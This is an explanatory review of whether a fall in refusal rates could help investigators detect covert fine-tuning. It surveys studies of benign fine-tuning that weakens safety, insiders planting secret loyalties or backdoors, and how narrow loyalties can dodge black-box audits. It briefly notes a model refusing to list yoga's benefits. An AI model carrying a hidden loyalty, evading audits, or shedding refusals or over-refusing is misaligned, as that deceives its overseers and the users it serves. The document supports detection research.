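# Can a drop in refusals reveal that a language model was secretly fine-tuned?

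## Why might a change in refusals reveal tampering?

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on building a bomb. Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on a smaller dataset, often makes the model refuse less, even when the data contain nothing harmful. Most of the research treats this as a safety problem for companies that customize models, but it might also help investigators detect tampering. If someone secretly fine-tuned a model to serve a hidden purpose, the training might also have changed its refusals, and an investigator who measured them might notice.

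### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. This task doesn't favor refusing, since the writing includes harmful material and a request for such material is more text to continue. Post-training, which is all the training that turns a pretrained model into a deployed assistant, adds the refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a routing problem, because the model already represents harmful content internally and post-training has to connect those representations to a refusal instead of an answer. If this is right, the harmful knowledge stays in the model, so a model can lose its refusals without learning anything new.

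Much of the work falls to supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts, writes or generates the reply each one should get, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make those replies more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective as a search for the weight change Δθ that minimizes

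−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where θ stands for the starting weights, sᵢ for the standing instructions given to the model in example i, uᵢ for the user's message and aᵢ for the wanted reply. To teach refusal, the developer mixes two kinds of example. The formula in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives weight α to harmful requests paired with refusals and weight 1 − α to harmless requests paired with answers. A larger α makes for a safer model and possibly a less useful one.

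Preference training usually follows, in which the model trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked as better. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100,000 such pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. In the safety pairs, the preferred reply was a refusal, generated by instructing the model itself to refuse. The contrast between the two replies teaches the model which categories of request to refuse.

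Suppose somebody fine-tunes the finished assistant on school mathematics. The supervised objective is the same as before, but the examples are different. It now rewards only good answers to mathematics problems, so nothing in it preserves the refusals as the weights change. This is benign fine-tuning, meaning that the data contain no harmful content and nobody intends to weaken safety.

### How researchers measure refusal

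Researchers measure refusals by giving the model a fixed set of harmful requests and scoring each reply. The refusal rate is the percentage of requests the model declines. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests the model fulfils or fails to refuse. Qi and colleagues assembled 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit, such as malware and fraud. They took some from existing collections, often with changes, and generated others with language models. The refusal shift is the change in refusal behavior between a reference model, which is an earlier or separately trained version, and the model under suspicion. At a refusal rate near 90%, random variation in which 330 requests were included gives each measured rate a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so small shifts mean little on a test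 this size.

Refusals are hard to count reliably. The easiest method is phrase matching, in which a program looks for stock wording such as "I'm sorry" and counts any reply without it as compliance. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses this method to count refusals of harmless requests, citing an earlier comparison in which it came close to the judgment of three human annotators. But it can miscount in both directions, as examples from Qi and colleagues show. One model, asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, wrote an article explaining that the evidence shows no link, and the program counted this as compliance because it contained no stock phrase. Another reply gave the harmful help requested but was counted as a refusal because it included the word "illegal", which was on the phrase list. Phrase matching is harder with newer models. Llama 2 refused in nearly fixed wording, according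 to *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), whereas Qwen 3 begins its reasoning with "Okay," whether or not it is about to refuse.

The usual alternative is to have a second language model judge the replies, but the results then depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the relevant usage policy and a scale of harmfulness from 1 to 5, and counted only the 5s. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) has the judge score replies from 0 to 100 on whether the model answered at all, regardless of whether the answer is harmful. A vague and useless reply to a dangerous request could therefore count as safe under the first method and as compliance under the second.

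The scoring method and cutoff can change the results considerably. Qi and colleagues used phrase matching and a GPT-4 judge to score the same replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a harmless dataset of instructions and answers. By phrase matching, the share of requests not refused rose from 11.2% to 44.6%. By the GPT-4 judge, the share with the top harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Both increases are large, but they differ by seven points. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight scoring methods to identical replies from two Llama models under one type of attack and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. With one judge, changing only the cutoff moved the rate between 1.3% and 4.6%. Llama 2 looked weaker under one automated classifier and Llama 3 looked weaker under another, while the human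 labels showed little difference. The second classifier had flagged some outright refusals as harmful, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

An investigator can't measure a shift in refusals by comparing rates from different studies, because both models need to be tested on the same requests and scored by the same rule. If that rule counts refusals by matching set phrases, the comparison may still be wrong, since fine-tuning can change how a model words its refusals. A model that used to open with "I'm sorry" and now declines in some other way would show a drop in measured refusals even if it refused just as often.

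### The insider and the investigator

The suspected tampering is that someone deliberately trained a hidden agenda, a goal or disposition concealed from the developer or users, into the model. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider nation-states the most likely attackers and insiders only moderately likely, but they link one method, corrupting post-training data, to people with access inside the company. An outsider can put poisoned text on the public web and hope that it ends up in pretraining data, but post-training data mostly come from private sources, so corrupting them usually requires inside access. They also think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly, because companies are more alert to poisoned data from the internet than from colleagues. The insiders *AI Integrity* warns about range from chief executives, who can often override security controls,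 to junior engineers, who have hands-on access to the data and the weights.

Actual cases of tampering are scarce. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites press reports of an intern who allegedly sabotaged a company's model training by altering code, but notes that information on the incident is limited. The case also involved sabotage, not a hidden agenda. There is better evidence that insiders have the opportunity to tamper with models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers have acknowledged that their current security cannot stop sophisticated insiders.

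The hidden agenda that worries people most is a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al.) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without anyone disclosing this to the model's operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at the AI company. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary from the research organization Forethought, describes two ways these loyalties vary. Breadth of activation ranges from a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to a model that continuously assesses its situation. Breadth of action ranges from one act specified in advance to whatever the model judges would help the principal.

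A loyalty that is narrow on both dimensions is close to an ordinary backdoor, a trained behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, the model might insert a known flaw into a piece of code when it sees a password. A model with a loyalty that is broad on both dimensions looks for a chance to help its principal in every conversation and chooses how to do it. Researchers have built narrow versions. For example, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) used supervised fine-tuning to install a loyalty to a politician. A narrow loyalty may disturb refusals less than a broad one because it changes less of the model's behavior, but all of a model's behaviors share the same weights, so only experiments can settle the question.

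Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) distinguishes companies by their security, which affects what evidence investigators have. In the best case, the company keeps a tamper-proof record of everything that went into training, and investigators can search the data themselves. Without that record, they have to rely on tests of the finished model. The note suggests that frontier companies are probably in a worse position than either, since they can't reliably prevent someone from swapping a deployed model for another. A refusal test would be useful where the records are missing, because it needs only the suspect model and something to compare it with.

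A reference model may well exist, since developers routinely save snapshots during training. The ideal snapshot would come from just before the suspect stage of training. One from before the safety training would be a poor baseline because it would refuse very little. Refusal counts can also be combined with other evidence. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI auditor that could inspect the fine-tuning data, question the models and run benchmarks before giving a risk score from 0 to 10. A refusal shift could be one item in such an investigation.

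### From a drop to a suspicion

Spelled out, the reasoning that leads from refusals to tampering goes like this:

1. Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data lowers its refusals.
2. Covertly training a hidden agenda into such a model is also fine-tuning.
3. So it should lower refusals too.
4. So a drop in refusals is a warning that someone may have tampered with the model.

There is evidence for the first premise. Guo and colleagues report that training on 100 harmless examples raised attack success rates from near zero to as much as 85.7%, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school mathematics substantially weakened refusals in two model families. But the size of the effect varies. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two branches of a model that differed in the last stretch of their pretraining. After identical later training, one branch lost far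 less of its refusal behavior than the other. If training often lowers refusals, but by an amount that depends on the model's history, the premise supports only a weaker step 3, that a hidden agenda *may* lower refusals. An unchanged refusal rate would then not rule out a hidden agenda.

Step 4 has a worse problem because it reverses a conditional probability. The first three steps concern P(drop | tampering), the probability of seeing a drop if someone has tampered with the model. The investigator wants P(tampering | drop), the probability of tampering given a drop. The two can be far apart, especially if tampering is rare. If harmless fine-tuning lowers refusals, as the first premise says, then many models that nobody has tampered with will also show a drop. Stronger evidence for step 1 is therefore a reason to expect more drops, but it also makes it harder to tell whether tampering caused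 any one of them.

Medicine has terms for this, which *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* defines. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom it correctly flags. Its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears, and its false positive rate is 100% minus the specificity. Fever is a familiar example of a nonspecific signal, meaning one with many possible causes. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model*, a study of undiagnosed fevers, lists infections, inflammatory diseases and cancers among them.

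Figures from South Asia show how weak such a signal can be as evidence for any one cause. *Diagnostic Value of Clinical Features to Distinguish Enteric Fever* covers outpatients in Bangladesh, Nepal and Pakistan who had been feverish for at least three days. On arrival, 59% of the patients with enteric fever (typhoid and paratyphoid) had a temperature above 99.5°F, but so did 44% of those without it (sensitivity 59.0%, specificity 55.9%). Of the patients with a raised temperature, only 13.1% had enteric fever. Step 4 conflates the same two quantities, the probability of the signal given the cause (here 59%) and the probability of the cause given the signal (here 13.1%).

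A refusal-based test for tampering gives a positive result when refusals drop by more than some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more tampered models but also wrongly flags more untampered ones. Evaluating the test requires two different experiments. To learn whether a hidden agenda would produce a visible shift, researchers can plant known agendas in models and check whether refusals change by more than the noise from the choice of requests, the scoring and the ordinary variation between training runs. To learn whether a visible shift would identify its cause, they have to compare the tampered model with models that went through a similar amount of ordinary fine-tuning, because comparing it with its earlier version can't separate the effects of tampering from those of fine-tuning in general. If the ordinarily fine-tuned models also lose 20 points of refusal, a 20-point drop can't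 distinguish them from the tampered one.

If nobody was supposed to train the model between two snapshots, ordinary fine-tuning can't explain a reliable shift in refusals, so somebody must have changed the weights. But an investigator who has both snapshots could learn that faster by comparing checksums, short fingerprints of the weight files, which Banerjee and Aarne recommend as a defense against swapped models. The refusal test is needed in the harder case, when the company did train the model for legitimate reasons and the investigator suspects that somebody added something extra to the training.

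## How far does harmless fine-tuning lower refusals?

The usual reference point is a 2023 study in which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary datasets and tested each model on their 330 harmful requests before and after. They trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) and, for Llama, followed the settings in Meta's official guide. Each model had the same system prompt (the instructions that precede a user's message) in both tests. Their harmfulness rate is the share of replies that the GPT-4 judge scored 5.

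Training on Alpaca raised that rate from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama, a smaller rise than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, which was from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly, a similar collection of instructions with human-written answers, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% in Llama. Training Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset for teaching language models to discuss images, raised it from 0% to 18.8%. All five runs made the models less safe, raising the rate by 11.5 to 26.3 percentage points, although most of the requests still didn't get a reply with the top score.

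How far refusals fell depended partly on the training settings. Meta's guide used a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ (which scales each adjustment to the weights) and a batch size of 128 (the number of examples averaged over for each adjustment). When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate to 5×10⁻⁵ and cut the batch size to 64, 32 or 16, the higher rate and smaller batches generally lowered refusals more. Extra epochs didn't reliably lower them further. Mixing in examples of refusals prevented only part of the drop. With 250 to 1,000 of them added to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses was about 20% to 22% instead of 31.8%.

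The GPT-3.5 figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune a later model, GPT-4o mini, on Alpaca and Dolly. The fine-tuned model fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original. The training log listed a safety evaluation, and the team infers that OpenAI had built safeguards into the service. An outsider can't separate the effects of the training and the safeguards, so most of the useful evidence comes from open models.

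### Recent results for the same model

Results for open models vary widely. Guo and colleagues report results at one extreme, after training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples for five epochs. They tested three versions of each model: as released, after extra safety training on 256 examples, and after extra safety training on about 10,000. They used GPT-4o mini to judge the replies to Qi and colleagues' requests.

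The released Llama model's attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The version with 256 extra safety examples rose from 0% to 85.7%, the highest rate in the study, and the version with 10,000 rose from 0% to 59.6%. The three Qwen versions ended between 63.6% and 72.4%. With 100 Dolly examples in place of Alpaca, all six models ended between 64.5% and 79.6%. These are averages over only two training seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples), but an effect this large and consistent is unlikely to be noise.

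*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, reports results at the other extreme. Its control condition was training on 1,000 ordinary examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. An AI judge scored replies to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). After training, the average was 1.04 for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.00 for Qwen3 4B. The Llama 3.1 model had started at 1.01, so its score barely rose. After a longer run, Llama 3.2 3B failed to refuse 4% of the requests. It failed to refuse 3% when trained on school mathematics and 2% when trained on summaries of chat conversations. The average scores on two other request sets were higher, up to 1.69, but without scores from before the training they can't show a change.

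The results in *RefusalGuard* fall in between. The paper presents a method for protecting refusals and, for comparison, includes ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. After this fine-tuning, attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests were 34% to 39% for Llama 3.1 8B and 39% to 46% for Google's smaller Gemma 2 2B. Fine-tuning Llama on medical questions or general instructions gave nearly the same rates, between 33% and 39.5%. In a separate analysis, the paper reports a rate of 7% for the Llama model before fine-tuning, so the increase was around 30 points.

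A fourth study found little change with the same mathematics dataset. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and gave it 1,840 harmful requests. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, flagged 5.1% of the replies before fine-tuning and 6.9% after.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct appears in all four of these studies, which makes a direct comparison possible:

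| Study | Harmless data | Weights trained | Learning rate | What the score counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 100 Alpaca examples | All | 5×10⁻⁵ | Replies judged unsafe | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | 100 Alpaca examples | Low-rank | 2×10⁻⁴ | Replies judged unsafe | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | 5,000 Alpaca examples | Low-rank | 2×10⁻⁴ | Replies judged unsafe | 6.2% | 44.8% |
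| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 Alpaca examples | Low-rank | 10⁻⁴ | Average harm, 1 to 5 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| *RefusalGuard* | GSM8K | Low-rank | Not stated | Successful attacks | about 7% | 34–39% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | GSM8K | Low-rank | 2×10⁻⁴ | Replies flagged as unsafe | 5.1% | 6.9% |

### Which differences in setup matter

Since the model is the same in every row, its original safety training can't be the main reason for the gap, though it has some influence. Among Guo and colleagues' three Llama versions, the one with the most extra safety training lost the least, but the one with a little extra lost more than the released model. Among the three Qwen versions, the released one ended with the lowest attack success rate. A Llama version that got its safety training from preference pairs rather than written refusals went from 0% to 67%. More safety training doesn't reliably give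 more protection, and none of these variations made a difference close to the gap between 75% and 2%.

The best candidate explanation is how much of the model the training can change. Full-parameter training can adjust every weight. Low-rank training, usually called LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small set of additions, typically less than 1% of the total. Guo and colleagues tried both on the same 100 examples. With low-rank training, the released Llama and Qwen models became slightly safer, with Llama going from 6.2% to 2.4% and Qwen from 7.3% to 4.5%. The worst of the six models reached 24.5% with low-rank training, compared with 85.7% with full-parameter training.

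The two methods also used different learning rates and batch sizes, which complicates the comparison. But neither difference obviously explains the result, because the low-rank runs had the higher learning rate and both kinds of run made roughly the same number of adjustments (20 to 25). Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this comparison. In one of their runs, low-rank training of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples left its average harm score at 1.00, the lowest possible score. This evidence suggests that most of the disagreement between the September and October papers comes from the training method.

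The amount of data matters too, mainly for low-rank training. When Guo and colleagues increased the data from 100 examples to 5,000, low-rank training raised the attack success rate from 2.4% to 44.8% on the released Llama model and from 4.5% to 9.1% on the released Qwen model. Under full-parameter training, the rate didn't grow with more data; Llama's was 75.4% after 100 examples and 71.2% after 5,000. Low-rank training seems to delay the loss of refusals more than prevent it, at least in Llama. Wang and colleagues' flat result doesn't contradict this, because their longest control run made about four passes through 1,000 examples, far less training than the five passes through 5,000 that produced the 44.8%.

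The choice of training examples also matters. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how strongly each would push the weights in the same direction as harmful training, then fine-tuned the released Llama model on the 100 that ranked lowest. The model ended at 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. A second ranking method gave a smaller reduction, to 66.7%. Careful selection can reduce the loss of refusals, but in these tests most of the loss remained.

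*RefusalGuard* is harder to reconcile with the other studies. Wang and colleagues and Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used low-rank training on GSM8K, but only *RefusalGuard* found a large loss of refusals. Different scoring might explain part of the gap with Vishnubhotla and colleagues, because Llama Guard flags unsafe content and a model can comply with a request without producing any. Scoring probably doesn't explain the gap with Wang and colleagues, who counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. That method, if anything, overstates compliance, yet their attack success rate was 3%, compared with 36% in *RefusalGuard* on the same AdvBench requests, though with a different Llama model.

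The remaining possible explanation is the training settings, but *RefusalGuard* doesn't give the learning rate, the number of epochs or the size of the low-rank additions. Its training may have been more intensive, since its Llama model solved 81% of the mathematics problems afterwards, compared with 68% in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study. This is weak evidence, though, because they warn that their method of extracting answers may have missed some correct ones.

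Differences in prompts might also shift refusal rates, but none of these studies tested this properly by changing the template that wraps the user's message while holding everything else fixed. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate before any fine-tuning varied from 0% to 5.5%, which they attribute to the different system prompts used with each dataset. That variation is small next to the losses they found, but it is as large as some of the shifts in the table. An investigator who tested the reference model with one system prompt and the suspect model with another could therefore find a shift of that size even if the two models were identical.

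The choice of harmful requests can reverse the direction of a small shift in refusals. After training on GSM8K, Vishnubhotla and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies much less often than before on one set of requests, SORRY-Bench, and more often on another. Large drops in refusals are more consistent across sets of requests. Guo and colleagues retested their most heavily safety-trained Llama model on a separate benchmark, StrongREJECT, where training on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate from about 10% to 53%, close to the 60% they had found on Qi and colleagues' requests.

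### Comparing models that still do their job

Guo and colleagues' most dramatic runs are poor examples of innocent fine-tuning, because the model lost general knowledge along with its refusals. A company normally fine-tunes a model to make it better at something, and would notice if it got much worse at everything else. The released Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Nobody would knowingly deploy a model that scored so close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen's score fell less after 100 examples, from 74.3% to 69.7%, while its attack success rate still rose by 56 points, so the loss of refusals isn't simply a by-product of general damage to the model.

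Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue more generally that researchers in this field choose learning rates, epochs and other settings more or less arbitrarily, then compare safety across models that differ in how well they learned the task. They propose choosing settings by task performance, as a practitioner would, and then measuring the resulting model's safety.

They applied this to four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each trained with low-rank updates on four tasks whose answers a program can check. For each of the 16 combinations, they used the version with the best task accuracy. The share of replies that Llama Guard flagged rose in 11 combinations and fell in 5. On the two tasks that call for written reasoning, mathematics and science, the largest rise was under two percentage points. Qwen3 4B's share of flagged replies fell from 27% to 8.5% after training on mathematics.

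Training on the other two tasks, ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions), made some models look more harmful than they were. After training on ARC, the flagged share rose from 27% to 49% for Qwen3 4B and from 7% to 36% for Qwen3 8B. When the team read the replies, they found that the models had learned to answer nearly everything with a letter or a word. A Llama model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE" to a user who wanted help destroying evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard flagged the reply as unsafe. These models had lost the ability to hold a conversation, and the classifier mislabeled their replies as harmful. An investigator who read only the totals would also have concluded that the models had become more harmful, so Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking that replies are coherent before interpreting any safety score.

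A good reference group for a suspect model is one with equal task performance. If a company says that refusals fell because of a legitimate coding project, it is fair to compare the model with others trained to the same coding ability, rather than with models trained until they broke. Even so, two models could have nearly the same accuracy and quite different refusal rates because one stopped training earlier. In this study, task accuracy kept rising through the five epochs for nearly all models, while safety generally got worse in the first two and then recovered. Fraser and colleagues saw no such recovery in their models, where harmful compliance either kept rising or stayed high.

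### How much is chance

Even if an investigator knows the data and all the settings, the outcome of harmless fine-tuning can vary between runs. Fraser and colleagues measured this variation by fine-tuning two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on Alpaca and on Dolly. They removed safety-related questions from both datasets and cut each to 14,624 examples. For every combination of model and dataset, they did five training runs that differed only in the seed, and saved a copy of the model after each of five epochs. They then gave every copy the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench and used a model trained by the benchmark's creators to judge whether each reply fulfilled the request.

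Fine-tuning substantially raised the share of requests fulfilled in every case, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs, the model from one seed fulfilled 73% of the requests and the model from another fulfilled 82%. The gap is about 40 requests out of 440, between models trained with the same data and settings. If the first had been an investigator's reference model and the second the suspect, the gap would have looked like evidence that they had been trained differently.

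Part of the variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each choice of words. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next word. Fraser and colleagues tested at 0 and at 0.7. The higher temperature always raised the Llama models' average compliance rate but made no visible difference for Mistral. When they tested the same model five times at 0.7, the results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

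They also tested whether training alone weakens refusals or whether the content of the data matters. They kept the Alpaca and Dolly questions but trained Llama 3.2 1B on answers it had written itself. Refusals fell much less. On the Dolly questions, the model was safer after one epoch than before training, and it ended only slightly less safe than it began. Much of the drop in refusals apparently comes from training on answers that differ from what the model would have written. An investigator could therefore see very different drops from two legitimate projects of the same size, depending on who or what wrote the answers.

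A model that fulfils more requests doesn't necessarily produce worse content. The team also scored the toxicity of replies to requests for hate speech. Training on Dolly raised both the average and the maximum toxicity in Mistral, but the average changed much less in Llama, even though Llama fulfilled more requests than before. When asked for insults to use on a relative, one Llama model produced a mild remark about the economy, which the judge counted as fulfilling the request.

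The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to repositories named Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, the names Meta and Mistral use for the plain pretrained versions. If the experiment used those versions, they had little safety training to lose, and the absolute rates of 73% and 82% are a poor guide to how fine-tuning affects a finished assistant. The spread between seeds is still the best direct measurement of its kind among these studies, though it might be narrower in a model that starts with firm refusals.

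Whether a model refuses a given request also depends partly on chance, even without further fine-tuning. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to each of four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Across the five seeds, it changed for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Some of the changes at temperature 0 came from the judge, which sometimes labeled similar replies differently.

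These flips matter much more for individual requests than for the overall refusal rate. The least stable model at temperature 1, Llama 3.1 8B, still gave its most common kind of answer about 93% of the time on average. If the flips are independent, most of them cancel out, and they give the overall refusal rate a standard error of about 1 percentage point on 876 requests, or 1.5 on 330. An investigator can reduce this error by sending each request several times. Repeating requests doesn't help with the variation between training seeds, because each seed produces a different model. Measuring that variation requires training more than once.

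### What to expect from innocent training

How far harmless fine-tuning lowers refusals depends a lot on the kind of training. Suppose an investigator flags any model whose rate of harmful or compliant replies rises by more than ten percentage points. Nobody had tampered with any of the models described here, so every flag would be a false alarm. The rule would have flagged all five of Qi and colleagues' models from 2023 and all 12 that Guo and colleagues trained with full-parameter updates on 100 examples. It would have flagged seven of Guo and colleagues' 12 low-rank runs on Alpaca with 100 or 5,000 examples. It would also have flagged the Llama models in *RefusalGuard*, but none of the control models for which Wang and colleagues report an attack success rate. Of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' 16 models, it would have flagged only two, both of which had stopped giving coherent answers.

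An investigator who doesn't know how a model was trained should therefore expect innocent training to do anything from improving refusals slightly to removing most of them. With some knowledge of the recipe the range gets narrower:

- Light low-rank training, on up to about a thousand ordinary examples, usually moves the rate by less than five points in either direction, although two of Guo and colleagues' safety-trained Llama models lost 11 and 24.5 points.
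- Heavier low-rank training can leave the rate almost unchanged or cost 30 to 60 points, and the published settings don't fully explain which.
- Full-parameter training cost 11 to 19 points at the settings Meta recommended for Llama 2, and 56 to 86 points in Guo and colleagues' short runs with a higher learning rate and smaller batches.

All the open models behind these ranges have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Large developers also train their own models on far more data, usually with refusals mixed in. Qi and colleagues found that adding refusals gave partial protection, which suggests that these developers' models would show smaller losses, though how much smaller is unknown. Repeating the company's declared training several times with different seeds would be a much better test of a particular suspect model than comparing it with published ranges. A shift well outside the spread of those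 runs would need some other explanation, and Fraser and colleagues' figures suggest that the spread could be nine points wide.

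## Why does harmless data weaken refusals?

Researchers have several explanations for why harmless training weakens refusals, and they disagree about which data are responsible. If any further training weakens refusals, an investigator should expect them to drop whenever a model is secretly trained to have a hidden agenda. If only certain kinds of examples have this effect, refusals will drop only when the covert training data include such examples.

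### The first few words of a reply

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that the smallest Llama 2 chat model began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The plain pretrained version gave harmful replies to 69% of the requests. When the researchers made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot", that fell to 2%. A pretrained model has already learned that text opening with such an apology rarely goes on to give instructions, so safety training can get most of its effect by making the apology more probable.

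To test this, they compared the pretrained and chat models on a set of harmful answers, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position they used KL divergence to measure how far apart the two models' predicted probabilities for the next token were. The gap was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

Chat models have stock openings for harmless requests too, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Most task datasets start directly with the answer. The model assigns a low probability to such a start, so fine-tuning makes its largest adjustments to the first few tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that these adjustments also disturb the openings of refusals. This would help explain why most of the harm appeared early when they fine-tuned the Llama model to summarize chat conversations. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first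 10 training steps, and had only reached 25.5% after more than 600.

They also tried adding a penalty that kept the predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's. After training on the chat summaries, the harmful share was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the summaries were almost as good. But the penalized runs also used a warm-up, in which the learning rate rose gradually over the first 10 steps, and this accounted for most of the drop. Warm-up alone brought the share down to 3.8%, while the penalty alone left it at 23.1%. On a dataset of database queries, either change was enough. The penalty mattered much more when the training data were openly harmful. For harmless data, then, the experiment is good evidence that the first few training steps cause the loss of refusals, but weaker evidence that they do so by changing the first few words of the response.

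Training on very short answers tests the explanation more directly, because all of the training falls on the opening. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Llama 2 model on 100 harmless examples with answers of fewer than four tokens. Its refusals fell sharply on the one category of harmful request they tested, and its replies became very short. When asked to recommend an addictive medicine, one such model replied "Cocaine." The explanation also fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that refusals fell much less when a model was trained on its own answers, which already begin the way the model would begin.

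The explanation that safety training mainly affects a reply's first few tokens may fit newer models less well. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current safety training as still concentrated in those tokens, but the paper also trains a model to assess each request before answering it. In that model, the training's effect is spread across the assessment and peaks near the decision whether to refuse. Models that reason before they reply might similarly make that decision well after their opening words.

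### Recognizing harm and complying anyway

Other researchers have looked inside the model for what controls refusal. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations. They calculated this direction at several layers and token positions and kept the version that controlled refusal best.

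Removing this direction from the models' activations largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The result held in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

If refusal depends on one direction, fine-tuning might weaken it by moving that direction. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, recalculated the direction at several points while fine-tuning Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 on reasoning problems and general conversation. It drifted in all three models, fastest in the first epoch and strongly in the layers nearest the output. They then added a penalty for changing the training examples' activations along the original direction. A moderate penalty reduced both the drift and the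 loss of safety without hurting performance on the task. A stronger penalty protected safety further but made the model worse at the task, so some of its protection may come from the model learning less.

A model fine-tuned on harmless data could refuse less often because it no longer recognizes harmful requests, or because it recognizes them and answers anyway. *RefusalGuard* makes a related distinction. It treats refusal as a cone of directions in the model's activation space rather than a single direction, and considers that fine-tuning might move the representations of harmful requests out of the cone or move the cone itself.

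Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, tried to separate recognizing harm from complying with requests in Llama 3 8B. They calculated one direction in the model's activations that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, and another that distinguishes compliant replies from refusals. In the middle layers the two were nearly at right angles, which suggests that recognizing harm and deciding whether to comply are largely separate processes. After harmless fine-tuning, the activations on harmful requests had moved far toward compliance but barely along the harmfulness direction, and harmful and harmless prompts still formed clearly separate clusters. The model apparently still distinguished harmful requests but was more likely to comply with them, although the clusters don't prove that it still uses the distinction.

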